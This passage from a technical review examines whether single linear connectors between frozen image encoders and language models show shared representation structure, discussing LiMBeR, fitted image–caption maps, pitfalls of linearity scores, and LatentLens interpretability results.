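| "what color is the" | 30.5 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 40.3 | 36.7 |
| "is the" | 64.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 65.3 |
| "how many" | 33.6 | 18.8 | 34.8 | 23.3 | 32.0 |

With CLIP as the image encoder, the linear connector lets GPT-J identify the animal or sport in an image. On yes-or-no and counting questions, GPT-J does worse with the image than without it. The data set has far more of these questions than questions about animals, so the losses cancel most of the gains.

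BEIT's 31.7%, below the score with no image, fits the same pattern. BEIT's image tokens carry some information, since they help with animals and sports, but they hurt elsewhere. The number of image tokens may be part of the reason. With four examples before the question, BEIT adds 980 image tokens to the input, while NF-ResNet50 adds 10 and does about as well on counting and yes-or-no questions as GPT-J does alone. BEIT's accuracy also fell from 34.4% with one example to 31.7% with four, whereas the other models improved. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the number of image tokens. BEIT's low score is therefore weaker evidence of missing visual information than it would be if they had.

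### BEIT passes on properties but few names

For a cleaner test, Merullo and colleagues generated captions for 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. CLIP's captions were correct 59% of the time and BEIT's 13%. The scoring probably understates both, because it split captions into single words and so may have missed two-word names. Polar bears and blue whales got 0% with every encoder. CLIP's captions for polar bears named things almost identical to a polar bear in a taxonomy of word meanings, presumably "bear".

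BEIT's captions named 85% of horses, 77% of zebras and 75% of tigers, but no pandas or raccoons. When they named the wrong animal, it tended to be a similar one. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on coarse visual properties, such as size or habitat, about as well as the other encoders, and does worse only on exact categories.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion varies in quality. One measure is how close the wrong answer is to the true animal in the taxonomy, where 1 means the same category. BEIT's mistakes averaged 0.80 and CLIP's 0.79, but choosing one of the 50 animals at random gives 0.76, so this measure barely distinguishes a close mistake from a random one. Another measure uses the data set's list of 85 properties, such as stripes or claws. It averages the property lists of the animals that the captions mention and scores how well this average ranks the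 true animal's properties above the rest. BEIT scored 0.89, against 0.71 for random animals and 0.74 for a random encoder. For grizzly bears, 0% were named correctly, but the property score was 1.00, against 0.70 for random animals. This is decent evidence that an animal's properties can reach the language model even when its name doesn't. It doesn't support "equally well", since NF-ResNet50 scored 0.96 and CLIP 0.98, though correct names also raise those scores.

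BEIT's captions might lack category names because the encoder's vectors don't separate the categories, or because they separate them in a form that no matrix can convert into something GPT-J can use. Only the second would be a failure of the linear connector. To find out which was true, Merullo and colleagues trained linear probes directly on the encoders' vectors. On COCO's 80 object labels, probes on BEIT did worse than probes on CLIP and NF-ResNet50 but much better than probes on a random encoder. They also trained probes on Conceptual Captions, the connector's training data, taking labels for 53 objects from the caption text. When a probe could read an object from the encoder's vectors, the generated captions usually mentioned it too.

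So most of the missing names seem to be absent from the encoder, at least in linear form. The probes give less clear evidence about the contrast between properties and names. BEIT was about as far behind on 12 broad groups such as "vehicle" as on the 80 specific labels. On CIFAR-100, a data set of small, blurry images, BEIT's probes beat those of NF-ResNet50, scoring 0.57 against 0.47 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

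Classification training gives the clearest comparison because it doesn't change the architecture. After BEIT learned category labels for images from its original training set, its score on COCO captions rose from 22.3 to 51.0, close to CLIP's. On NoCaps, a caption set with a wider range of objects, it passed CLIP (45.3 against 43.9). Since BEIT had never trained on full captions, category labels alone seem to be enough to organise an encoder's vectors so that one matrix can connect them to GPT-J.

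### A replication with CLIP and Gemma

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) also connected a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 to a frozen language model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2b-it, with one linear adapter. They chose this design so that they could analyse image tokens with sparse autoencoders already trained on Gemma. They trained only the adapter, first with one pass through 595,000 image–caption pairs and then with three passes through the 665,000 instruction examples of LLaVA-1.5.

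| Benchmark | Frozen CLIP + Gemma 2B | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InstructBLIP 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, questions about scenes (%) | 39.6 | – | 62.0 | 49.5 |
| MME, perception | 920 | 832 | 1,506 | 1,137 |
| MME, cognition | 291 | 244 | 302 | 254 |
| POPE, is the object there? (%) | 72.6 | 69.2 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA Bench, open answers | 50.3 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 59.8 |

The model performs about as well as the original LLaVA, which also has a linear connector but uses a larger language model that was trained on images. It performs much worse than LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, it does worse mainly on questions about objects that are not in the image. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly answered "yes" to about 40% of these questions, compared with about 7% for LLaVA-1.5.

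The 22-point gap on GQA should not be attributed to the single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer connector, but it also has a language model more than three times as large, trains that model on images, and takes in images at a higher resolution. In Liu and colleagues' own step-by-step comparison, the second connector layer added only 0.5 points on GQA, though with a tuned language model. The size of the language model probably matters much more. Lee and colleagues attached Kimi K2.6's encoder to several frozen language models, keeping the data and the connector design constant across the Qwen3 family. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro's exam questions was 31.9% with the 4-billion-parameter model, 41.3% with 8 billion and 45.3% with 14 billion, while accuracy without images hardly changed. At 32 billion, accuracy with images levelled off at 43.4%. Their connector was a two-layer network, but there is no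 obvious reason why a linear one would benefit less from a better language model.

Venhoff and colleagues do not report how Gemma performs without the image, so it is hard to say how much of the 39.6% comes from vision. The share can be small. For example, GLM-5.2, the largest language model that Lee and colleagues used, scored 63.6% on the MMMU exam questions without images and 71.4% with them.

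A frozen encoder and language model can be compatible even if they score poorly together. Lee and colleagues trained the connector for GLM-5.2 on 1,000 more examples of matching points between two views of a scene. Accuracy on that task rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, with the encoder and language model unchanged. The encoder already supplied the necessary information and the language model could use it, but the connector had not yet learned to pass it on.

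### One matrix or two layers under the same training

*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests the connector's second layer in the fairest way, by changing nothing else. The experiment used CLIP and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, and followed LLaVA's two training stages, with 558,000 captions for the connector alone and 665,000 instruction examples for the joint training. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the two-layer connector scored 41.6 and the linear one 39.9.

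They then skipped the first stage and started the second with connectors initialized in other ways. From random weights, the two-layer connector reached 41.5 and the linear one 37.6. From a starting point computed without any training, the linear connector scored slightly higher, at 44.7 against 44.2. That difference may be noise, since they give error margins of about 0.6 for similar runs with the two-layer connector. But changing the starting point moved the linear model's score by 7 points, more than the second layer did in either comparison. The linear connector's disadvantage therefore seems to come mainly from training rather than from what a matrix can express, at least when the language model goes on to train on images.

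Developers of specialised models still tend to add a second layer. *PoseLLM* (2025), which locates body joints in photographs, replaced the single matrix of its predecessor LocLLM with a two-layer network and reports better generalisation. This need not conflict with the results for general benchmarks, because joint positions are harder to pass on than the name of an object.

In all of these comparisons, the language model learns from images. A strict test of whether a linear connector is enough would keep the language model frozen and vary only the connector. In their frozen-model experiments, Merullo and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues used only linear connectors, and Lee and colleagues used only nonlinear ones, so the results don't show how much a second connector layer helps a frozen language model.

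### From a working matrix to similar spaces

Merullo and colleagues conclude from LiMBeR that language models and vision models "learn conceptually similar representation spaces". Their reasoning follows *model stitching*, a method Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, in which a researcher joins part of one network to part of another through a small trained layer. If the combination works, the two networks must represent things in compatible ways, because the small layer could have contributed little to the result. The inference relies on four premises: the language model uses the image, only the matrix has adapted, the matrix could not have produced the match by itself, and such a match means that the two representation spaces have similar structure.

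The captions show that GPT-J uses the image. They name 59% of the animals with CLIP and 0.4% with a random encoder. Merullo and colleagues note that captions can overstate what GPT-J gets from the image. Once it has recognised a beach, it may add a sandcastle because sandcastles are often mentioned after beaches in text. This affects how much detail can be credited to the image, but it can't explain the animal names.

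Nothing but the matrix adapted in LiMBeR, since both models were frozen. How much depends on this premise is clear from the untrained starting point of Gröger and colleagues, which they call PORTAL. It uses about a thousand images and the language model's word embeddings, with no captions. It finds the directions along which the image vectors vary most, does the same for the word embeddings, and maps the largest image direction to the largest word direction, the second largest to the second largest, and so on for 512 directions:

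$$W = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_t/\sigma_s)\,V_s^{\top}, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s .$$

The columns of $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the image and word directions, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the spreads along them, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means. The formula does not connect a picture of a horse with the word "horse", and even the sign of each direction is arbitrary. Yet after the joint training stage, models that started from PORTAL reached 96–106% of the score of models whose connectors had first trained on 558,000 captions. Models with a random start reached at least 82%. Good performance after the language model has trained on images is therefore no evidence that the two spaces matched beforehand.

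CLIP learned from captions and NF-ResNet50 from category labels, so only BEIT can be used to test whether training on images alone produces a compatible space. Its results are the weakest of the three.

The main objection to the stitching argument concerns the third premise. Researchers trained the matrix through GPT-J, so training could find any input vectors that make GPT-J produce the right words. Researchers find ordinary soft prompts for text tasks in the same way.

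There is evidence that connectors learn such prompts. Lee and colleagues first trained theirs on answers that contained no reasoning. Afterwards, the frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned before answering in only 19% of responses to MMMU-Pro, even in its reasoning mode. The connector had learned to output vectors that discourage reasoning, an effect unrelated to the picture's content. A linear connector can do this too, because every image token contains a constant part, $b$ plus $W$ times the average patch vector, which training can shape into an instruction. There is a hint of this in LiMBeR's scores. With no examples before the question, GPT-J answered 20.6% of visual questions correctly without an image and 25.3% with tokens from a random encoder, even though those tokens could have carried almost no information about the picture.

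The results with random encoders also provide a first answer to the objection. If the matrix could find working prompts for any set of vectors, it should have found them for these, but the captions scored only about 5. The matrix therefore cannot recognise a horse by itself, and the encoder's vectors must already contain the information in an accessible form. However, this control provides little evidence about whether the encoder's space resembles GPT-J's, because random encoders also do badly in linear probes. They would fail whether the matrix relies on similar structure or only on categories that are easy to separate.

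The second reply is that a single matrix can't do much beyond rotating, stretching and projecting what the encoder gives it, but these operations allow a lot of freedom when there are few categories. Let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the average encoder vectors of $m$ categories, and let $p_1,\dots,p_m$ be *any* vectors in the language model's input space. If the $v_i$ are linearly independent, some matrix $W$ satisfies $Wv_i=p_i$ for every $i$. An encoder of width 1,024 allows up to 1,024 such categories, far more than the 50 animals or the 80 COCO objects.

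Suppose an encoder represents cats as (1, 0, 0), dogs as (0, 1, 0) and trucks as (0, 0, 1), all equally far apart. Suppose also that the language model says "cat" for the input (5, 1), "dog" for (5, 2) and "truck" for (0, 4), so that cats and dogs are close together and trucks are far away. The matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}5&5&0\\1&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

converts all three perfectly, although nothing in the encoder makes a cat more like a dog than like a truck. Swapping the first and last columns would make the model call every cat a truck, and it would do so just as reliably. What a working matrix shows in this case is that the encoder separates the categories linearly. That is a claim about the encoder, and a linear probe would have established it without a language model.

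The capacity reply is stronger for combinations. Fifty animals in thirty settings make 1,500 scenes, more than a matrix of this width can assign to arbitrary vectors. To handle them all, the matrix needs scene vectors that are roughly the sum of an animal vector and a setting vector, and the language model has to be able to use the result. CLIP and BEIT can avoid this requirement because GPT-J can get the animal from one image token and the setting from another. NF-ResNet50 has little or no room to do this, since it supplies only two image tokens. It still scored 36.2 on captions, so each of its vectors probably encodes several things at once in a form that GPT-J can separate.

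The captions offer little evidence of shared structure for anything except objects. On SPICE, which scores the parts of a caption separately on a scale of 0 to 100, the CLIP model scored 25.1 for objects, 3.8 for attributes such as colour, 1.8 for relations and 0.08 for numbers. Merullo and colleagues' version of MAGMA showed the same pattern, so the linear connector may not be the cause of the lower scores.

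The remaining question is whether a match implies similar structure. If "similar" means that concepts close together in one space are close together in the other, Merullo and colleagues tested this directly. They took images and captions for ten animals, computed how similar the animals are to each other in each encoder and in GPT-J, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlations were very low for all four encoders, one of them random. Merullo and colleagues suspect the measure is at fault, with some reason, since BEIT also scored as unusually similar to a random encoder. The comparison also used GPT-J's last layer, whereas the matrix maps into its input. Still, the low correlations are what one would expect if the matrix works as in the cat, dog and truck example.

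If "similar" means equivalent up to a linear map, as in their original hypothesis, then the input spaces of two language models that are both similar to the same image space must also be similar to each other, at least for the concepts that images contain. Kimi's encoder works with both Kimi and Qwen3 models. But when Lee and colleagues fitted the best affine map from Kimi's word embeddings to those of Qwen3 models, over the 95,369 vocabulary entries that they share, it left 77–89% of the squared length unexplained. This evidence is not conclusive, because their connectors are nonlinear and most vocabulary entries have nothing to do with images. A fit restricted to visible things might be much better.

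Captions that get the animal wrong tend to name one with similar properties. These mistakes reflect similarity in the encoder, because if an encoder gives walruses and seals nearly the same vectors, any classifier trained on those vectors will confuse them. The mistakes would look the same however GPT-J's space was arranged, so they aren't evidence that the two spaces have similar structure.

A better test would leave a concept out of the connector's training, for example by removing every image that contains a zebra and every caption that mentions one. If the matrix only pairs each category with an input that works, nothing in its training would lead it to map zebra pictures to an input that makes GPT-J output "zebra". But if the two spaces have similar structure, a matrix fitted to horses, tigers and other animals should map zebra pictures to roughly the right place, and GPT-J should name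 at least some of the zebras. Merullo and colleagues did not hold out concepts in this way.

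## Fitting a linear map directly, and scores that mislead

A good caption is indirect evidence that image and text spaces match, because training adjusts the connector through the whole language model. Researchers can test linear predictability without the language model by turning each image and its caption into single vectors with separate encoders, then computing the matrix that best maps image vectors to caption vectors. The same kind of regression, run from the token states at one layer to those at the next, tests layer-to-layer linearity. A high score on either test can mean much less than it seems to.

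### Predicting a caption's vector from an image's

Write $z_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $t_i$ for the vector of its caption. Least squares finds

$$\min_{M,c}\ \sum_i \lVert Mz_i+c-t_i\rVert^2 ,$$

and since a formula gives the answer, no gradual training is necessary. To score the map, researchers apply it to new images and rank a pool of new captions by cosine similarity with each result. Top-5 retrieval is the share of images whose own caption comes among the first five. With 500 captions in the pool, guessing succeeds 1% of the time.

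Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, fitted such a map on 320 image–caption pairs from COCO and tested it on 500 others. They scored both retrieval and matching, in which an algorithm pairs all 500 images with all 500 captions at once. The text encoder, a version of RoBERTa, was trained only on text. The three image encoders were CLIP's, trained on images with captions; ConvNeXt, trained on images with category labels; and DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without captions or labels.

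| Image encoder | Finding the image for a caption: matching / top-5 (%) | Finding the caption for an image: matching / top-5 (%) | ImageNet-100, category correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.7 / 59.1 | 72.6 / 83.9 | 76.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 31.3 / 46.1 | 43.8 / 65.7 | 84.5 |
| DINOv2 | 45.1 / 65.4 | 56.2 / 75.9 | 73.5 |
| CLIP with its own text encoder, no fitted map | 97.1 / 96.1 | 97.1 / 98.5 | 86.1 |

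The DINOv2 row is the most informative, because nothing in the training of either encoder could have aligned them. A matrix fitted on 320 examples still paired about half of the new images and captions correctly. This is better evidence of shared structure than BEIT's captions in LiMBeR, but the structure may be coarse. Random COCO photographs differ mostly in subject, so a map that captures only the subject, such as a kitchen or a giraffe, will pair many of them correctly. Maniparambil and colleagues developed a related retrieval method, and in the errors they show, the wrong image still closely matched the caption.

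If the same map is used in both directions, matching should give the same result. CLIP's jump from 42.7% to 72.6% therefore implies that each setting used a different fitted map, presumably one from images to captions and one from captions to images. A caption leaves out much of what is in the image, so the best map one way is generally not the inverse of the best map the other way.

They also ran a test close to the zebra test, in which a concept is absent from the fitting data. They kept the 320 COCO pairs for fitting but took the 500 test pairs from NoCaps, which includes objects that COCO lacks. In the image-to-caption setting, matching accuracy fell from 56.2% to 46.8% for DINOv2 and from 43.8% to 22.8% for ConvNeXt. CLIP with its own text encoder scored slightly higher on NoCaps than on COCO, so the new images are not harder in themselves. The map evidently carries over to new objects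 to some extent, but how far is unclear because the NoCaps score combines familiar and unfamiliar objects.

The small number of pairs makes these figures hard to interpret as a measure of linearity. DINOv2's vectors have 1,024 entries, so many different matrices convert all 320 training images into their captions exactly. More pairs would probably raise the scores. The researchers' own method, which pairs images with captions so that similar images get similar captions, scored 66% on matching with DINOv2. That score doesn't show that the relation is nonlinear, because they chose the 320 pairs for their method by clustering, which added 8 points in a separate comparison, but chose the regression's pairs at random. A two-layer network trained on 320 pairs also did about as well as the matrix, with 59.8% against 56.2% on matching and 73.0% against 75.9% on retrieval.

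Maniparambil and colleagues used *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) to study many encoders at once. CKA compares a table of similarities between images with a table of similarities between their captions, and equals 1 if the tables agree up to scale. For DINOv2 and the RoBERTa encoder, CKA was 0.72 on 5,000 COCO image-caption pairs. It fell to 0.46 when they shuffled a fifth of the pairs and to 0.01 when they shuffled all of them, so the agreement depends on which caption belongs to which image.

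Merullo and colleagues had found almost no agreement of this kind, but they used GPT-J's last layer and compared ten animals, which differ less from each other than kitchens and ski slopes do. Maniparambil and colleagues used encoders whose training places similar sentences close together, and left out GPT-style models because it is hard to get one vector for a whole sentence from them. Their results concern sentence vectors and may not hold for the input space that a connector maps into.

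CKA was higher for image encoders trained on more data. DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2 trained on 1.2 million images, scored 0.40–0.45. The smallest DINOv2 scored about 0.65, even though it has a quarter of the parameters of the larger DINO. The text encoders ranged from 11 million to nearly 5 billion parameters, but their size made little difference. Among encoders trained on similar amounts of data, training with captions or labels raised the score. However, CKA does not test linear predictability. Stretching a space along one axis changes the similarities that CKA compares, but a fitted matrix can undo the stretching.

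### A higher cosine with worse retrieval

*Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning* (Paischer, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2023) fitted a matrix from CLIP's image vectors to its caption vectors. The captioning system, ReCap, uses the matrix to find stored captions close to a new image, and a language model then writes a caption based on them. Computing the matrix took about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. CLIP had already learned to match images with captions, so ReCap's success is not evidence about separately trained encoders. But the matrix was fitted on far more image-caption pairs than the vectors have dimensions, so it shows more clearly what a fitted map does.

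They compared two kinds of map. *Orthogonal Procrustes* allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between image vectors, so it can fit well only if the images are already arranged much as the captions are. Ordinary least squares allows any matrix. On COCO test data, they found:

| CLIP image vectors | Average cosine with own caption | Top-ranked caption correct (%) | Top-ranked image correct (%) |
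|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.297 | 60.7 | 34.3 |
| Rotated (Procrustes) | 0.512 | 45.3 | 35.4 |
| Mapped by any matrix | 0.699 | 33.3 | 41.5 |

The unrestricted map more than doubled the cosine and nearly halved the share of images that retrieved a correct caption. Both can happen because the cosine depends only on the correct caption, while retrieval also depends on the wrong ones. Suppose "a horse in a field" is at (1, 0.5) and "a horse on a beach" is at (1, −0.5). If the field photograph is at (0, 1), its cosine is 0.45 with the correct caption and −0.45 with the wrong one, so retrieval succeeds. Moving the photograph to (1, 0), the average of the two captions, raises its cosine with both captions to 0.89, so retrieval has to pick between them at random.

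Least squares shifts its predictions towards such averages wherever the image vector only partly determines the caption. Paischer and colleagues similarly suggest that the map brings an image closer to every caption that fits it. This suits captioning, and their best captions came from the unrestricted map. But the lower retrieval score is the relevant one for judging whether the map preserves the difference between a field and a beach.

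The map was also partly specific to its data. When ReCap's stored captions came from the target data set, its CIDEr-D score on Flickr30k was 68.8 with a matrix fitted on Flickr30k and 63.9 with one fitted on COCO. On VizWiz, which has photographs taken by blind people, it scored 62.3 with a matrix fitted on VizWiz and 53.1 with the COCO matrix.

### When a matrix cannot fail

Razzhigaev and colleagues' layer-to-layer score generalises Procrustes analysis by allowing any matrix $A$, not only rotations. They compute the score on the same tokens they used to fit $A$, so it depends heavily on the number of tokens.

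The near-perfect scores that Mussabayev and Mussabayev report for LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion come from 16 random questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens show a slight decline that OmniFusion's do not. Mussabayev and Mussabayev suggest that this is because OmniFusion's more elaborate connector leaves less work for the language model.

The text result was guaranteed, because least squares fits 4,096 weights to only 1,563 equations for each output coordinate. Unless some inputs repeat or are linear combinations of others, the score is 1 whether the layer is linear, nonlinear or random. The first layer can be an exception, because a repeated word enters it with the same vector each time. Beyond that layer, the jaggedness of the text curve they report for OmniFusion most likely comes from rounding or some detail of the fitting procedure.

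Anyone can check this with the software Razzhigaev and colleagues published. Its example compares two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors of width 10, which should score about 10/999, or 0.01. If the vectors had width 1,000, the score would be 1.

For image tokens, the answer depends on whether Mussabayev and Mussabayev pooled them. They define the score over the tokens of one input sequence, but they describe an implementation that gathers the tokens from all sequences into one collection per modality. Pooling seems more likely. An image in LLaVA-NeXT yields fewer than 3,000 tokens, so separate fits would all score 1 and could not produce the decline they report. With pooled tokens, random targets would score only the 0.19 mentioned earlier, so sample size alone cannot explain a score near 1. But the tokens come from at most 16 images, and patches of the same image resemble each other,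 so there are fewer independent examples than tokens.

The score also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. If one direction holds 80% of the variance, a matrix that predicts only that direction scores 0.8. Mussabayev and Mussabayev measured the share of variance along the direction with the most variance, which they call *anisotropy*. For LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens it rose towards the middle layers and then fell, while for OmniFusion's it stayed low throughout. Part of the difference between the two models' image curves could therefore come from how their variance is distributed.

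### What the residual stream adds to the score

Each layer adds its output to the state it receives, so most of the new state is a copy of the old one. Let $X$ hold the states before a layer and $Y$ the states after it, both with their means subtracted. The layer's change is $D=Y-X$. Because $XA-Y=X(A-I)-D$, a fit to the states leaves exactly the same error as a fit to the change, and

$$1-S_{\text{state}}=(1-S_{\text{change}})\,\frac{\lVert D\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

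A small change therefore guarantees a high $S_{\text{state}}$ whatever the layer does. To learn about the layer itself, a researcher has to fit $D$ and divide the error by the size of $D$.

Suppose four tokens have states −2, −1, 1 and 2 along one direction, and a layer adds 0.3 to the outer two and subtracts 0.3 from the inner two, giving −1.7, −1.3, 0.7 and 2.3. A later layer may depend on this change to tell the two groups apart. The multiple of the old state that best fits the new state is the old state itself, which leaves a squared error of $4\times0.3^2=0.36$ out of a total sum of squares of 10.36. So $S_{\text{state}}=0.965$, although $S_{\text{change}}=0$. The change is still fully predictable from the old state $x$, since it equals $0.2x^2-0.5$.

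By the same reasoning, Mussabayev and Mussabayev's score without the residual part equals their original score, because their printed formula does not rescale the change. In the four-token example, the formula would return 0.965 instead of the correct answer, 0. Unless their software does something different, their corrected scores contain no new information. Their conclusion that layers contribute less in these models than in text-only ones does not follow from these scores.

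Better measurements exist for text models. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted a linear map directly to the output of the small network inside each layer of three models of width 768, leaving out the residual stream, and scored the fit on held-out tokens. GPT-2's scores ranged from 0.996 in the third layer to 0.22 in the ninth. In the second layer, GPT-2 scored 0.95 and Pythia 0.45, though both are the same size and use GELU, so one cannot predict the score from the architecture. In TinyLlama, a larger model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two layers tested scored only 0.04–0.07. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) studied the same component in Google's text encoder BERT and found that a linear fit left 30–60% of the variance unexplained.

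Almost all of GPT-2's 0.996 score came from one output direction with very large variance. When each output coordinate was scored separately, the median was only 0.16. A matrix with a high score can also be a poor replacement for the component it was fitted to. In llama-160m, a linear fit to the first layer's small network scored 0.96, but replacing the network with the fitted matrix raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 76, from a base of about 41.

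Whipp found similar profiles on an encyclopedia, a novel and a book of mathematical puzzles. But image tokens differ from text tokens much more than these texts differ from each other, so scores for text may not apply to images. Fine-tuning on a task also raised the linearity of the layers' changes in every model Razzhigaev and colleagues tested, by between 0.004 and 0.38. Most developers of vision-language models fine-tune the language model, so if it scores higher than the original text model, the increase could come from the extra training rather than from the images.

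$S_{\text{change}}$ may be low because the layer computes a nonlinear function of the token's own state, or because attention brings in information from other tokens, which no function of the token's own state can predict. Whipp avoided this ambiguity by testing only the small network, which processes each token separately. A high $S_{\text{state}}$ supports the conclusion that linear tools can detect most of the variance at one layer in the next, but it is not evidence that the layer's computation is linear.

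### A procedure for measuring linearity

The following steps work for image–caption pairs and for layers, except where noted.

1. Hold out whole images. COCO has several captions per image, and each image gives hundreds of tokens, so a random split of captions or tokens would put the same image on both sides.
2. Fit on several times more examples than the input has dimensions. Whipp used 15,000 to 30,000 tokens for a width of 768. If there are too few examples, first reduce the inputs to their main directions.
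3. Compute the least-squares solution exactly. For one layer of GPT-2, a linear map that Whipp trained for 3,000 steps scored 0.25, while the exact solution scored 0.95.
4. For layers, fit the change, and report its size relative to the state.
5. Compare with a model that always predicts the average target. This matters most for cosine scores, such as the one in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), which is the average cosine between real and predicted outputs. If the outputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1), predicting (10, 0) every time gives a cosine of 0.995.
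6. Shuffle the pairs, fit again and score again. Shuffling only among similar images, such as photographs of horses, tests whether the map captures more than the subject.
7. Train a small nonlinear network on the same examples. If it does no better on held-out data, the shortfall may come from missing information or from too few examples, and there is no evidence that it comes from nonlinearity.
8. Report retrieval, or the median score over output coordinates, alongside the total variance explained.

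To see how much these steps matter, consider an imaginary layer of width 4,096 with the same numbers of tokens as in *MLLM-Microscope*. Suppose its change is a tenth as long as the state and comes entirely from other tokens, so that a token's own state doesn't help to predict it. If the states are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, the expected scores are:

| Tokens used for the fit | Scored on | State | Change |
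|---|---|---|---|
| 1,563 | the same tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,563 | new tokens | 0.37 | −0.62 |
| 21,964 | the same tokens | 0.992 | 0.19 |
| 21,964 | new tokens | 0.988 | −0.23 |

A negative score means that the fitted map does worse than predicting the average. The 0.37 would be higher with real states, whose variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With 1,563 tokens, held-out data reveal the problem, but with 21,964 the held-out score for the state is still 0.988. Shuffling doesn't reveal the problem there either, because shuffled states would score only about 0.19 on the tokens used for the fit, which makes 0.992 look like a real result. Only the scores for the change show that the matrix has learned nothing about what the layer does. A nonlinear network couldn't predict this layer's change either, though it could predict the change perfectly in the four-token example.

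## Where image tokens land among text representations

Researchers can also examine what lies near image tokens in the language model's space without using a fitted map. The tokens could lie close to word embeddings, close to the states that text reaches several layers in, or in a region of their own. Their location affects which tools will work, because a tool built on text states from one layer may fail on vectors that resemble text from another layer, or no text at all.

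### The nearest words in the embedding table

The simplest comparison is the embedding lens, which ranks word embeddings by their cosine similarity to an image token. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that the best score was only about 0.1 for most patches. By comparison, the best match among 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.07. By the output layer, the top words often fitted the patch, although the paper's examples show two words hand-picked from the top three.

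The ranking of neighbours can be useful even when the cosines are low. With the language model OLMo-7B and CLIP, Krojer and colleagues saw top cosines of 0.07 to 0.15, yet early on they found that 40–60% of image tokens had a relevant word among their neighbours. The share depends heavily on the language model. It was 34–62% across their OLMo models, 20–50% with Llama 3 and below 20% with Qwen2, though all three used the same image encoders and training recipe.

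### How LatentLens works

A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, while an image patch gets its vector from an encoder that has already taken the surrounding patches into account. Krojer and colleagues therefore compare image tokens with text tokens in context. Their method, LatentLens, has three steps:

1. Run 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions, from a data set called Visual Genome, through the language model as plain text. Save the states of their tokens at eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and the last two), with up to 20 contexts for each vocabulary entry at each layer.
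2. Take an image token's state at any layer and compute its cosine similarity with every saved text state, whichever layer that came from.
3. Return the five closest, with their phrases. For a patch showing a church tower, one result was "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

Nine models were trained for the experiment, one for each pairing of a language model (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B or Llama 3 8B) with an image encoder (CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2). CLIP and SigLIP had been trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. The encoders and language models stayed frozen while the connector between them, a three-layer MLP, was trained on long captions. Six released models with up to 72 billion parameters were also tested.

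GPT-5 judged the results for 100 patches per model. It received the image with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, together with the five words, and a token counted as interpretable if at least one word was related to the image. The word could name something visible in the box, describe a related idea, or name something elsewhere in the image. In 1,020 cases that the researchers also labelled, its labels matched theirs 84.4% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%.

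Averaged over all 15 models and all layers tested, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. Results varied widely among the released models. Molmo-7B-D reached 86% and Molmo-72B reached 78%, while Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B were at 55–62%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B were at only 33–35%.

The comparison between the three lenses is somewhat uneven, because LatentLens chooses among about 27,000 vocabulary entries that occur in descriptions of pictures, while the other two rank the whole vocabulary, including fragments of program code. Restricting the other two to the same 27,000 entries would make the comparison fairer. The choice of corpus cannot explain the whole result, because a connector trained for only 100 steps scored about 12% with the same corpus. However, a connector trained only to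 answer whether an object is at the top or bottom of the image scored 38%, mostly through a few generic words such as "upper" and "background", so some of the 68% is probably credit for such vague matches.

### A single matrix does about as well

To find out what the result depends on, Krojer and colleagues retrained the combination of OLMo and CLIP, changing one thing at a time. The original scored 72.3%.

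| Change | Interpretable tokens (percentage points) | Neighbours shared with the original, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Trained to answer "top" or "bottom" | −34.2 | 0.0 |

Replacing the three-layer connector with one matrix changed the score by 0.2 points. It changed the neighbours only slightly more than retraining with another seed, which replaced half of them. If these runs used 100 patches like the main experiment, the 0.2-point difference is far smaller than the sampling error, and even the gain of 5.5 may be noise.

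Most of these image tokens lie near text about the same things, even with a linear connector. Good captions alone would not require this. It counts against the objection to LiMBeR that a connector could learn arbitrary inputs that happen to make the language model produce the right words, since arbitrary inputs would not be expected to lie near such text. But the result depends on the training task. When the connector only had to make the model output "top" or "bottom", it learned inputs with none of the original neighbours, so a working connector is not enough to conclude that image tokens resemble text.

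### Image tokens resemble text from the middle layers

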